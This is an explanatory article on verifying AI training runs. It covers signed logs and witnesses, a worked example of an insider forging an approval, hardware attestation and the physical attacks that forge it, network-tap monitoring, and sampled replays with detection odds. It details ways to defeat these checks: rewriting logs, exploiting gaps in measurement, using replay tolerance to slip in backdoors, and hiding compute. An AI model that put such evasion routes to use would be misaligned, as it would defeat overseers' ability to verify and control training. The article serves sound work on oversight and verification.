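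Engineers can use the same structure for large files. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) gives each named block of weights in a model file, and each cell in a data table, its own digest. When a check fails, the verifier learns which layer or label changed. This also helps identify accidents, since one corrupted block suggests a storage fault more than a deliberate swap of the whole model.

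*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) puts the chance of undetected tampering in a log of N entries at no more than N × 2^−κ, where κ measures the strength of the digest. With a million entries and κ = 128, that is about one in 10^32. This bound holds only if someone has kept copies of the log's earlier roots outside the operator's systems. Otherwise, an insider can rewrite the log without being detected.

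### Keys, clocks and outside co-signers

Someone who steals an ordinary signing key can forge old entries as well as sign new ones, so the theft casts doubt on everything the key ever signed. Forward-secure signatures limit the damage. The signing software replaces the secret key at set intervals, for example every hour, by putting it through a calculation that nobody can reverse, and then deletes the old key. The public key stays the same. A thief who takes the current key can forge entries from that hour onwards but cannot recover the earlier keys needed to forge older ones. This works against thieves, including AI agents that get at the key, but not against an operator who plans to cheat and keeps copies of the old keys.

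Dates have a similar weakness, because an operator can set its own clock to any time. An outside party can fix the latest possible date of an entry by signing the log's root together with the current time. Slides presented at the IETF (2024), an internet standards body, compare three designs for such signatures, and in two of them the signature covers a timestamp. The operator can fix the earliest possible date by including in the entry a number that nobody could have known sooner, such as the latest value from a public source of random numbers. With both, a verifier knows that someone wrote the entry between, say, 14:00 and 15:00 on 6 May, though the event it describes could have happened earlier.

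An operator can also keep two logs. It might show a regulator a log with no mention of a disputed dataset, while its engineers see the full one. Each log would be consistent, with valid signatures and a valid tree. A-SIT, an Austrian centre for information security, calls this a split-view attack. One defence is for readers to compare the roots they have seen, but this fails if the regulator and the engineers never talk.

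Outside co-signers, usually called witnesses, routinely make this comparison. As transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains, a witness remembers the last root it signed for each log. When the operator sends a new root, the witness asks for proof that the log has only grown since then, and signs only if the proof is correct. In the sample in *tlog cosignature*, a specification for these signatures, the witness handles only the log's name, the number of entries, the root and some signatures, so the operator does not have to reveal any data or settings.

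One honest witness is enough to show that a log has only grown, but catching a split view takes several. Suppose there are N witnesses and a reader accepts a root only if at least M of them have signed it. Two conflicting roots would need 2M signatures, so at least 2M − N witnesses must have signed both, which an honest witness would never do. If readers require ten signatures from 15 witnesses, an operator would have to corrupt at least five witnesses to get both roots accepted. If they require only seven, the operator could show one log to seven witnesses and another to a different seven without corrupting any. However, a higher requirement means that fewer witnesses can be offline. When ten signatures are required, no root can be accepted if six witnesses are offline.

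The witnesses also have to be independent. An article on transparency.dev describes a network of 15 small devices that trusted custodians keep in different places. But one team designed the devices and operates the network, and the article acknowledges that more independent organisations would strengthen it. A training operator's witnesses would ideally include a competitor, a regulator and a university.

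Somebody other than the witnesses has to read the entries, because witnesses do not check whether an entry is true or permitted. Laurie's draft standard for Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for websites' security certificates, relies on monitors for this. Anyone can watch the logs and act on a certificate that looks wrong. Someone with a signed receipt for an entry can later demand proof that the entry is in the log, and failure to provide it is evidence against the log. In a training pipeline, each reviewer could receive an automatic notice of every approval in their name, which would let them discover a forged one.

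### A crash, a restart and a forged approval

The log below is for a short imaginary run that saves a checkpoint every 10,000 updates, or every 16 hours. After a crash, the team finds that a mistake in the cleaning code left file 112 full of cut-off sentences. Training first used that file at update 14,000, so the team goes back to the checkpoint at update 10,000.

| Entry | Time | Event | Signed by |
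|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 May, 09:00 | Manifest A: 576 data files, code, environment, settings, initial weights | Engineer and reviewer |
| 2 | 4 May, 10:00 | Run starts from the initial weights under manifest A | Training system |
| 3 | 5 May, 02:00 | Checkpoint at update 10,000 | Training system |
| 4 | 5 May, 18:00 | Checkpoint at update 20,000 | Training system |
| 5 | 6 May, 04:15 | Crash near update 26,400 | Training system |
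| 6 | 6 May, 11:00 | Manifest B: corrected file 112 replaces the old one, from update 10,000 | Engineer and reviewer |
| 7 | 6 May, 12:00 | Run restarts from the checkpoint in entry 3 under manifest B; team abandons the checkpoint in entry 4 | Training system |
| 8 | 7 May, 04:00 | New checkpoint at update 20,000 | Training system |
| 9 | 7 May, 20:00 | Checkpoint at update 30,000, the finished model | Training system |

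Witnesses sign the root at 18:05 on 5 May, when the log has four entries, and again at 04:05 on 7 May, when it has eight. The verifier keeps both roots.

The run has two different checkpoints for update 20,000, which would look suspicious without the log. The verifier can see from the log that the finished model descends from entries 3, 7 and 8, and that someone approved the data fix an hour before the restart.

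Suppose an insider secretly added a 577th file to the data when the run restarted. On 10 May, the insider learns that the verifier plans to replay part of the run. The replay will fail unless the approved data includes that file. The insider controls the log server and has stolen the signing keys of the training system, an engineer and a reviewer. The insider writes a false approval for file 577, dates it 11:30 on 6 May, and inserts it after entry 6. The insider then edits the restart entry, now entry 8, to refer to the new approval, and recalculates every digest and signature after the inserted entry. The log now has ten entries, and every link and signature is valid.

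The verifier calculates the root of this log's first eight entries. The first six are the originals, so D1234 and D56 are unchanged. Entry 7 is now the false approval and entry 8 is the edited restart, so D78 is different, and so are D5678 and the root. This root does not match the one the witnesses signed on 7 May, and the insider cannot produce a proof that the original eight-entry log grew into this one. If the verifier also kept the intermediate digests, it can tell that the alteration begins in entry 7 or 8.

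The insider could instead add the false approval at the end of the log, where it would break nothing. But it would then be entry 10, and the witnesses' next signature would show that it was not yet in the log on 7 May, which was well after the restart it was supposed to authorise. A verifier who requires each approval to be logged before the change it authorises would reject it.

Cheating would have been easier in the 34 hours between 18:05 on 5 May and 04:05 on 7 May, when the witnesses signed nothing. An insider with the same keys who inserted the false approval on the evening of 6 May would have had to rewrite only the restart entry, and the witnesses would then have signed the false version. If the witnesses signed every hour, the insider would have at most an hour to rewrite an entry before they signed it.

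### False entries and missing ones

A signature shows whose key signed which bytes, but not whether those bytes are any good. *AIBoMGen* acknowledges in its threat analysis that a poisoned dataset in a valid format would pass its checks. *AcroMELD* likewise says that its record-keeping "does not make an experiment intrinsically correct".

A tamper-evident log can preserve an entry that was false when it was written. Suppose a program calculates a file's digest at 09:00 and the training code reads the file at 10:00. If someone swaps the file between those times, the log will show the original file's digest even though the training used different data. Calculating the digest from the data that the training code receives prevents this, but the program that does the calculation can be altered too. The log's reliability therefore depends a good deal on whether the people who run the training can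 change the program that records it.

Omission is the hardest problem because a log contains no trace of an event that nobody recorded. In the example, all nine entries would have passed every check in this section if the insider had left the log alone instead of trying to explain file 577. An outside investigator who relies on the operator's records, as in the OpenAI case, has the same problem.

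Spoczynski and colleagues argue that Atlas can expose undeclared inputs and deliberate omissions because it tracks every dependency. This holds for files that pass through the stages Atlas monitors, but Atlas does not expose extra documents that the operator mixes into a dataset elsewhere before importing it as a single file.

Operators can make it harder to leave entries out of the log. They can configure the cluster to start a job only if its manifest has been logged, and the storage system to load a checkpoint only if its digest is in the log. These rules stop accidental omissions and most casual ones, but not an administrator who can switch them off. Operators can also require entries on a fixed schedule, so that a missing checkpoint record is a warning.

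A verifier can also compare the log with records that other people keep. The example run did 26,400 updates before the crash and 20,000 after the restart, which at 625 updates an hour is about 74 hours of computing. If the data centre's electricity records show that the cluster ran at full power for 90 hours, the operator needs to account for the other 16 or so. This comparison would catch a long secret training run, but it would miss file 577, because replacing some approved data with other data takes no extra time or power.

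## Using hardware to show what software ran

A log cannot reveal file 577 if the software that writes the entries never records it. The verifier therefore needs a way to confirm that this software is the approved version without relying on the operator's staff. Hardware attestation can provide one, but recent attacks have shown that the verifier has to trust anyone with physical access to the machine, as well as the chip's manufacturer.

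### From power-on to a signed report

Hardware attestation is mostly used in cloud computing, where customers run software on a provider's machines. Each customer gets a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer, and a program called the hypervisor runs many of them on one physical machine. Normally the hypervisor can read and change everything inside them. A trusted execution environment blocks this access, partly by encrypting the virtual machine's memory with a key that only the processor holds. Engineers call the result a confidential virtual machine, and AMD sells the feature as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX.

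The customer also needs to know which software is running inside. A computer starts in stages, with the firmware loading the core of the operating system (the kernel), which then loads the applications. In a measured boot, the machine calculates the digest of each stage before running it and combines that digest with the value in a measurement register. Software can add to this register but cannot set it to a value of its choice. The rule is:

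new value = digest of (old value, digest of the next stage)

This is the same hash chain that protects a log. If someone swaps the kernel, the final value will be different, and nothing that loads later can change it back.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that in AMD's version a separate security processor on the chip measures the starting memory page by page, producing a digest that covers each page's contents, address and permissions. In a typical setup, the measured memory includes the firmware, the kernel, a small set of initial files and the start-up options.

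The security processor also signs the result. AMD builds a different secret into every chip at the factory, and the security processor derives its signing key from that secret and the current firmware version. The check then works as follows:

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The software in the virtual machine passes on the nonce and asks for a report. The security processor signs about a kilobyte of data, which includes the measurement, the firmware version, the security settings and the nonce.
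3. The verifier downloads the chip's certificate from AMD and follows its signatures back to AMD's root key. The verifier should keep its own copy of the root key, because an attacker on the network could supply a fake one.
4. The verifier uses the certificate to check the signature on the report.
5. The verifier compares the measurement with the digest it expected. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent, that the firmware is recent enough, and that debugging is off, since debugging would let the host look inside.

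The fifth step requires a known-good digest, which the verifier should calculate from source code it has reviewed. This works only if building the same code twice gives exactly the same file, and a single embedded timestamp can prevent that. A verifier that instead accepts a digest from the operator learns that the operator's chosen software is running, but not what that software does.

The nonce goes into a 64-byte field that the software can fill with anything. The software could add the digest of a training manifest, which would tie the manifest to that software on that chip. AMD also lets the customer sign the expected measurement in advance. The security processor then stops the launch if the software's measurement does not match.

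### Joining the GPU's report to the processor's

A report on the processor alone leaves out the GPUs, which do most of the computation. NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its H100 generation of GPUs. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the mode's design by intercepting messages between its parts. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU, and the GPU signs its reports with a key derived from that one. The confidential mode depends on a confidential virtual machine on the processor, which sends the GPU code and data over an encrypted connection.

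The check for GPUs resembles the one for processors. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), the GPU signs a report that contains the verifier's nonce. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, requests the matching reference digests from NVIDIA, and compares them with the GPU's measurements. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which the verifier checks the processor's and the GPU's reports together, and the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connection only if the evidence is valid. If a machine has several GPUs, the links between them are also encrypted.

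A GPU's report shows that a genuine GPU is in confidential mode somewhere. The verifier relies on the software in the virtual machine to confirm that this GPU is doing the work, and on the processor's report to verify the software itself. If the processor's report is false, the GPU's report proves very little.

Outsiders also cannot easily judge how well the GPU's protection works, because NVIDIA has published few details and most of the components are closed. Gu and colleagues could not test several GPUs together because their eight-GPU machine did not support that in confidential mode at the time.

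### A run on thousands of chips

On a cluster, the verifier has to repeat the check for every machine. *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential clusters, puts each machine's GPU evidence into a combined report, which a central service checks. If the 1,024 GPUs used for Olmo 3 were installed eight to a machine, the verifier would receive 128 combined reports, containing 128 processor reports and 1,024 GPU reports in total. Software could check these quickly.

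It is harder to be sure that no machine is missing from the list. During training, the machines repeatedly pool their proposed adjustments to the weights, so a single machine without a report could add poisoned ones. The attested software can prevent this by exchanging data only with machines that have valid reports. Machines break down during long runs and their replacements need reports too, so the tamper-evident log should record which machines took part in each stretch of training.

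A valid report can also come from the wrong machine. In July 2026, SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reported that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden had found that an attacker could show a client a genuine report from an honest server while diverting the client's data to a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. Valid reports from a training cluster therefore do not fully prove that the machines that issued them did the training.

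### What a valid report establishes

A valid report establishes that a genuine chip, running a certain version of its firmware, loaded software with a certain digest. The nonce shows that the report is new.

The measurement will match even if the approved program contains a backdoor or a serious bug. Asad and colleagues also point out that a report on the starting state covers only that state, so an attacker who breaks into the software later will not change the measurement.

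The standard measurement also leaves out files that the software reads from disk after it starts and anything it downloads. If the training program reads its grader from a file, an engineer could edit that file every day without changing the measurement. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for attestation to fail. The security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI system and found that settings outside the measurement were a major source of weaknesses.

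Operators can close much of this gap by including the digest of a configuration file in the measured start-up options. A small program, which the chip also measures, then runs first and enforces that configuration. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, does this. In a training pipeline, the configuration could be the signed manifest, and the measured program could stop the run if it found an unlisted file. That would have blocked file 577 on any machine running the program.

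The insider could still have used a different machine, or a second virtual machine on the same one. Confidential virtual machines are isolated from each other, so a report from the attested one contains no information about its neighbour. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations a second, where 1% of the capacity is hidden. Even if every report from the other 99% were valid, the 100 hidden GPUs would together do 10^17 operations a second and reach 10^24 operations, the strictest threshold in one proposed AI treaty, in about 116 days.

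### When the operator owns the machines

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that someone with physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000 could obtain the keys behind Intel's attestation and use them to forge reports. An earlier estimate had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000. The attack worked on fully updated machines that had Intel's trusted status. The team could also run GPU work with no protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation check.

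The manufacturers did not dispute the result. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of its products' protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states the same about AMD's products and adds that AMD plans no mitigations.

This position is defensible for cloud computing, because the customer worries mainly about the provider's software and administrators, and the provider keeps the machines in a locked building. As Asad and colleagues explain, AMD's design is meant to protect against a cloud company that misuses its control of the hypervisor, but it relies on that company not to attack the hardware. The position is much weaker when an AI developer owns the data centre, because the verifier is then checking the party that has the keys to the building, the staff to carry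 out an attack and as much time as it needs.

Hardware attestation remains useful in that case, but against fewer attackers. It makes tampering harder for an outside intruder, an engineer who never enters the data centre, or an AI agent that has only software access. It provides little protection against executives who can order a technician to modify a server. Renting machines from an independent cloud company helps, because the developer would then need help from that company or from a corrupt employee there, though a cloud company that has invested heavily in the developer is less independent.

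A year later, the physical weakness in existing machines still had no fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not update the memory encryption in current processors, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) also concludes that a fix requires new hardware. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) showed that an attacker with brief physical access and a device with $159 of parts could forge reports on Intel's system and interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD's.

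Flaws that attackers can exploit without touching the memory hardware are easier to fix. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes Mior, an attack that forges AMD's reports but requires control of the server's hypervisor and start-up firmware. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August and planned to send server makers a further update in December. A verifier should therefore keep raising the minimum firmware version it accepts. Otherwise, an operator could leave a server unpatched and use the old flaw to forge its reports.

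Some services have responded to TEE.fail by checking that a processor is in a secure data centre, or by accepting only listed processors. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse each machine it looks after. These measures are sensible for cloud customers, but the verifier needs the endorsement to come from someone other than the operator, preferably after an inspection, because an operator's endorsement of its own machines is another operator statement.

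### Attesting each step of the training

Many attacks on trusted execution environments steal secrets, including keys that an attacker can use to forge reports. In *VerifiableFL*, Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) therefore designed a system whose evidence does not depend on keeping the training secret. They built it for federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together without sharing their data. A hospital, for example, trains a copy on its own records and sends back only the changes to the weights.

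Each task runs in what Guo and colleagues call an exclave. The hardware prevents other software from changing anything inside the exclave but does not hide its contents. The only secret is the signing key, which stays in the separate security processor, so an operator who could read everything in the exclave still could not forge a record.

After its initial report, the exclave produces a record for each task. The record contains digests of the task's inputs, code and outputs, and the hardware signs it. Suppose a hospital's training task takes in model 3f2a and dataset 88d0 and produces update c514. The next task, which adds random noise to protect patients' privacy, should have c514 among its inputs. If it has c977 instead, someone changed the update between the two tasks. An auditor links the records from the finished model back to the original datasets and looks for unapproved code, mismatched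 digests and missing steps. If the hospital had skipped the noise, the records would show its update going straight from the training task to the task that combines everyone's results.

This method would also suit an ordinary training pipeline, since in-toto links pipeline steps in much the same way. The method covers one of the gaps described above because the records identify the data the software received after it started.

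In the team's tests, training was less than 12% slower than with no protection, but the largest model tested was GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, about 1/250 as many as the larger Olmo 3 model. An auditor's computer took 19 seconds to check the signatures and link the records in a simulation with 100 participants and 1,000 rounds of training. Those records took up 162 megabytes. The protected disk's read speed was 62% lower than normal, which could matter for a pipeline that reads trillions of tokens.

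Guo and colleagues could not build the full design, because it requires a change to AMD's private firmware. Their prototype uses a software substitute for the security processor's signing function, and they describe its guarantees as slightly weaker. They also exclude advanced physical attacks and datasets poisoned before training.

Because an exclave does not keep its contents secret, it should withstand attacks that only read memory, as long as the signing key stays in the security processor. But it depends as much as a confidential virtual machine does on the protections that stop outsiders from changing memory, and DDRop and Mior interfere with those protections.

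### Checking the network traffic instead

Another option is to collect evidence outside the AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches for runs that use thousands of chips for months. Features inside the chips could give the most detailed view of their activity, but the verifier may not trust the suppliers, and the operator might have to replace insecure chips. Separate monitoring devices could be added to existing data centres and designed mainly for security, although some versions would need new hardware next to the chips.

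Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes a system of the second kind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published this working paper in June 2026. It deals with agreements between rival states, where neither side would accept chips that the other could have tampered with. The system would work as follows:

1. Optical splitters copy the traffic on the cables that lead into and out of a group of AI machines. Simple devices called network taps calculate digests of this traffic and send only the digests to the verifier. The operator stores the traffic itself.
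2. The verifier later picks some of the digests at random. The operator must supply the matching traffic to a closed auditing system on its own site.
3. Computers in the auditing system confirm that the traffic matches the digests. They then re-run the declared work to see whether it produces the recorded output.
4. The verifier receives a short result in a format that both sides agreed in advance.

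The operator and the verifier each use their own computers for the third step, and their results must match. The operator receives a copy of everything the taps send, so it can recalculate the digests and confirm that the taps are not leaking its data. Each side therefore needs to trust only its own hardware. The shared parts are optical components such as splitters, which contain no programmable logic and can be taken apart and inspected by both sides.

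In the example run, if the insider had brought file 577 in from outside the cluster, it would have passed through a tap, and the verifier would hold digests of traffic that could not be explained by the approved manifest. Someone who edited a grader already inside the cluster might send nothing through a tap, so detecting that edit would depend on re-running the right part of the training.

The proposal depends on several demanding assumptions:

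- The verifier knows about every relevant data centre. Cankaya leaves the search for hidden ones to other methods.
- All communication with the monitored machines goes through the taps. The operator must have no usable way around them, such as radio signals or the power lines.
- Cameras, sensors or guards protect the equipment, and both sides can trust its installation, which the draft does not yet specify.
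- A repeat of the work gives exactly the same numbers, which requires the operator to control or record details that affect rounding.
- A cheating operator wants to avoid getting caught, as in Aumann and Lindell's model, so random checks can deter it.

Training is harder to monitor than everyday use of a model. A group of a few hundred chips can answer users' questions with relatively little traffic going in or out, but in a large training run, all the machines exchange huge amounts of data with one another. The taps would have to surround the entire cluster or sample its internal traffic at speeds that Cankaya lists as a research problem.

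Cankaya wants the monitoring equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. These are targets, since nobody has yet built a complete system and tested it against attacks. Cankaya says the paper is partly meant to find out where other researchers disagree with the design. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both built-in and external monitoring until research has advanced substantially. They recommend combining such systems with whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which could also help find hidden data centres.

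## Re-running samples of the training

Cankaya's monitoring proposal relies on computers that repeat some of the declared work. A verifier can also do this without network taps if the operator has kept the right records. In a replay, the verifier re-runs a stretch of training from a recorded checkpoint and checks whether the result matches the next one. This tests the calculation itself, so the verifier does not have to trust the software that wrote the log.

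Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, explains why the verifier cannot simply re-run everything. A full repeat would take as much computing as the original run, the final weights would probably not match exactly, and most operators would refuse to hand over all their data and settings. The verifier therefore re-runs a sample:

1. During training, the operator logs digests of the data order and, at regular intervals, of a checkpoint.
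2. Once these records are fixed, the verifier chooses stretches at random.
3. For each chosen stretch, the operator supplies the starting checkpoint, the data and the settings. The verifier checks them against the logged digests.
4. The verifier re-runs the stretch, compares the result with the recorded checkpoint at its end, and accepts any difference within an agreed tolerance.

An operator who knew in advance which stretches of training would be re-run could train honestly on those and cheat on the rest. *OVIG* therefore calculates the selection from the operator's commitments and a public random value that appears only after the operator has posted them.

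Replay could have caught file 577, the unlisted file in the example run. The finished model's record has three stretches of 10,000 updates each. If training used file 577 only in the last stretch, a verifier who replayed one stretch at random would have a one-in-three chance of choosing that one. The replay would use only the 576 approved files, so it would end at different weights from those in the record. The verifier would still have to decide whether the difference was too large to come from rounding.

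The verifier also needs hardware that can run the model, which may be expensive. Choi and colleagues suggest that the operator could re-run a chosen stretch of training on its own cluster, saving checkpoints more often. The verifier would then pick a shorter stretch within it, and the two would repeat this until the stretch was short enough for the verifier to replay.

### Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data

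*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed replay mainly as a way to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The real owner has the intermediate checkpoints, while a thief usually has only the final weights. The owner's record contains the settings, the weights at regular intervals, and the examples used in each update, along with digests of those examples. If training started from an existing model, that model needs its own record.

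To save computing, the verifier replays only the largest changes in each pass through the data. Honest updates tend to be small, while a forged record is likely to contain a large jump somewhere. But *SciCheck* notes that later researchers found forgers could produce records that passed these checks with less computing than honest training takes. Choosing the largest changes is also a poor way to look for a backdoor, because an insider who adds a few documents may not cause a large change anywhere.

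Choi and colleagues took on a harder opponent in 2023. Their Proof-of-Training-Data method is meant for an operator who really did train the model, has plenty of computing power, and wants to lie about the data. Besides the random seed calculated from the dataset, the method includes a memorisation test, which relies on the model's tendency to be unusually good at predicting text it has just seen. For each example, the verifier calculates:

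memorisation score = average loss on held-out text − loss on the example

Loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. A declared training document's score is the average loss on held-out text minus the loss on that document, so losses of 3.00 and 2.95 give a score of 0.05. Scores usually peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on a document, then fade. The verifier can therefore take 1% of the documents from each stretch and check that their scores peak at the checkpoints the operator's record implies.

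This needs no re-training. Choi and colleagues estimate that their new tests use 1.3% of the original training compute, not counting any replays. They trained a model with 124 million weights and examined published checkpoints from models with up to 1 billion. The effect was clearer in the larger models but weaker near the end of training, when the updates are smaller.

The verifier can also use the scores to estimate the most declared data the operator could have skipped. The verifier measures how much each document's score rose over the stretch and finds the level that 10% of held-out documents fall below. Skipped documents should behave like held-out ones, so if the operator had skipped everything, about 10% of the declared documents would fall below that level too. If only 4% do, the operator skipped at most about 40% of them.

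Added data is much harder to find, because the verifier cannot score a document it does not know about. In one experiment, the team added 5% more data from a different source to a single stretch of training. The memorisation test showed nothing unusual, but the weights moved noticeably further than in other stretches, and a replay confirmed the difference. A verifier can therefore use how far the weights moved to choose some stretches for replay, as long as it also chooses others at random.

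### Why an honest replay does not match exactly

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 gives 0, and adding 1 to that gives 1. But if the computer adds −65,504 and 1 first, it has to round the sum to −65,504, because the format cannot represent −65,503. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

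A GPU adds many products at once, and its design affects the order in which it adds them and how it rounds the results. Badash and colleagues ran the same four-term calculation on two NVIDIA chips. The correct answer is 0.002. An A100 returned 0.0020 and an L40S returned 0. Each training update starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences like this can accumulate.

Results can also vary on a single chip. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking models in use, explains that the order of additions often depends on the machine's workload at the time. Software that fixes the order removes much of this variation if the model, software and chip stay the same. But it can slow the work down, and the verifier may not have the same chips as the operator.

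Badash and colleagues avoid both problems by reproducing the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. They ran small test calculations to work out how NVIDIA's matrix-multiplication units order and round their calculations, then wrote a program that does the same. Its results matched the GPU's exactly in every test, on three generations of chips and with matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. The operator does not have to change anything. But an ordinary processor is far slower than a GPU at this work, and the verifier would also have to reproduce the other operations in each update and the order in which thousands of GPUs combine their results.

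The operator can also record how the original run rounded its numbers, so that the verifier can round the same way. *OVIG* reports that a method of this kind needs about 1,149 times as much storage and 4.75 times as much extra computing as its own. Most replay systems instead accept differences within a tolerance.

### What the tolerance lets through

The verifier has to set the tolerance high enough for honest runs to pass, and a cheat can use whatever room that leaves. *SciCheck* measures the error in a replay as:

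error = distance from the replay's final weights to the recorded ones ÷ distance the replay moved

An error of 0.01 means the two results differ by 1% of the distance the weights moved during the replay. To set the tolerance, the verifier replays parts of its own honest run and multiplies the largest error by ten. The tests covered three kinds of small model. For an image classifier whose calculations were not exactly repeatable, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. In one test, a cheat trained for only the first 35 updates of a 50-update stretch and made up the rest. The result passed because its error was 0.58 and the tolerance was 0.65.

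Longer stretches tend to need a looser tolerance, because rounding differences have more time to build up. *OVIG* measured how much an attacker could gain from the looser tolerance. At each update, the attacker nudged the model towards chosen wrong answers as far as the tolerance allowed. When the tolerance was based on the distance between weights and the verifier checked every update separately, the attack never succeeded on a language model with 4 billion weights. With stretches of 400 updates it changed 31% of the targeted answers, and with stretches of 2,000 it changed all of them. The same attacker also got past a version of the memorisation test, changing 86% of the targeted answers.

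OVIG checks gradients instead of weights. A gradient is the list of adjustments to the weights that training calculates from a batch of data. Using the same data, the verifier calculates one gradient at the weights its replay reached and another at the weights the operator recorded, then compares them. The verifier examines the whole spread of differences because a single total can hide a large change to a few weights.

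The team ran the same training on ten GPU models from NVIDIA and AMD to measure how much honest runs can differ. OVIG allows differences up to three times the largest they saw. With this limit, the attack described above failed for every stretch length up to 2,000 updates. OVIG also caught every tested case of skipped data, out-of-date gradients, reduced numerical precision and altered inputs. It wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest stretches, even when the team reused the limit with a different dataset.

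Longer stretches also need much less storage. In a fine-tuning run of a million updates, lengthening each stretch from one update to 2,000 cut the stored evidence from 90.6 tebibytes to 46.5 gibibytes. With five verifiers checking 5% of the run, the extra computing was 14.3% of the computing used for training.

These results are encouraging, but the cost figures come from a run that adjusted only about 25 million of the model's weights. The limit was measured rather than proven, so it may have to be measured again for a new chip or training method. The design also does not cover attacks on the optimizer's state.

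### How many updates to replay

Suppose a run has N updates, someone has altered m of them, and the verifier replays k chosen at random. Assume for now that replaying an altered update always exposes it. The first choice misses the altered updates with probability (N − m)/N. If it misses, one fewer honest update remains, so the second misses with probability (N − m − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying all k of these fractions gives the chance of missing every altered update. When k is a small share of N, the answer is close to:

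chance of missing = (1 − m/N)^k

Suppose a verifier replays 300 of the 100,000 updates in a run. If 1,000 updates are altered, the chance of missing them all is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of detecting the alteration. If only ten are altered, the chance of missing them all is 0.9999^300, or about 97%, and the chance of detection falls to about 3%.

The verifier misses each altered update with probability 1 − k/N, and misses all ten with a probability of about (1 − k/N)^10. Restoring the 95% chance of detection requires reducing this to 5%. That gives k/N = 0.259, so the verifier would have to replay about 26,000 updates, more than a quarter of the run. If only one update were altered, it would have to replay 95,000.

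A loose tolerance makes these figures worse. If replaying an altered update exposes it only half the time, the chance that the 300 replays catch at least one of the 1,000 altered updates falls from 95% to about 78%.

The formula also shows that the chance of detection depends on how widely an attacker spreads the poisoned data. The larger Olmo 3 model had about 690,000 updates, so a verifier who replayed 1% of them would re-run 6,900. If an attacker scattered 250 poisoned documents over 250 different updates, the verifier would have about a 92% chance of replaying at least one of those updates. But the 250 documents in the experiment by Souly and colleagues came to only about 420,000 tokens, and an update uses about 8 million. An attacker could fit them all into one update, and the chance of detection would then be 1%. The main runs in that experiment scattered the documents at random, so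 they do not show whether putting them all in one update would work as well.

Shavit uses similar reasoning to plan chip inspections. In one example, an owner has 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs and an inspector wants a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run. Shavit estimates that the inspector would need about 770 chip inspections a year for a run of 10^25 operations, but about 24,000 for a run the size of GPT-3, which used roughly a thirtieth as much computing.

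If the operator has something to lose, a low chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating. OVIG's operator pays a deposit and forfeits some or all of it if a replay fails. With stretches of 2,000 updates, a run of a million updates has 500 stretches, and a 5% check covers 25 of them. Someone who altered a single stretch would have a 5% chance of getting caught. The deposit has to exceed the expected gain from cheating, and it grows quickly as that gain rises. By *OVIG*'s formula, if a backdoor were worth $1 million to the operator and the system wrongly rejected 0.5% of honest runs, the deposit would have to be about $21 million, less the fee for the job, which is a lot to ask of a company that rents out GPUs.

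### Statistics in place of replays

Replays take a lot of compute, so it would help if a verifier could spot a dishonest run from its statistics. *SciCheck* tests this idea. The operator reports summary figures for every update, such as the size of the gradient and how consistently it points in one direction. The verifier trains its own model to the same specification and compares the two sets of figures. It also replays ten stretches of 50 updates each.

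The statistics can detect some crude tampering. If a cheat reverses the sign of a share s of the adjustments in each update, the measure of consistency falls to about (1 − 2s)² of its honest value. Reversing 30% of them cuts it to about 16%, which is easy to notice. But when a cheat stopped training early and filled in the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of earlier figures, no statistical method in the tests did much better than chance at telling these runs from honest ones.

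The replays caught most of the cheats, at about the rate the formula predicts. When a cheat made up 10% of the run, replaying ten stretches should have missed it 35% of the time, and the measured miss rates were between 31% and 49%, depending on the model. Replaying 29 stretches would reduce the expected miss rate to below 5%.

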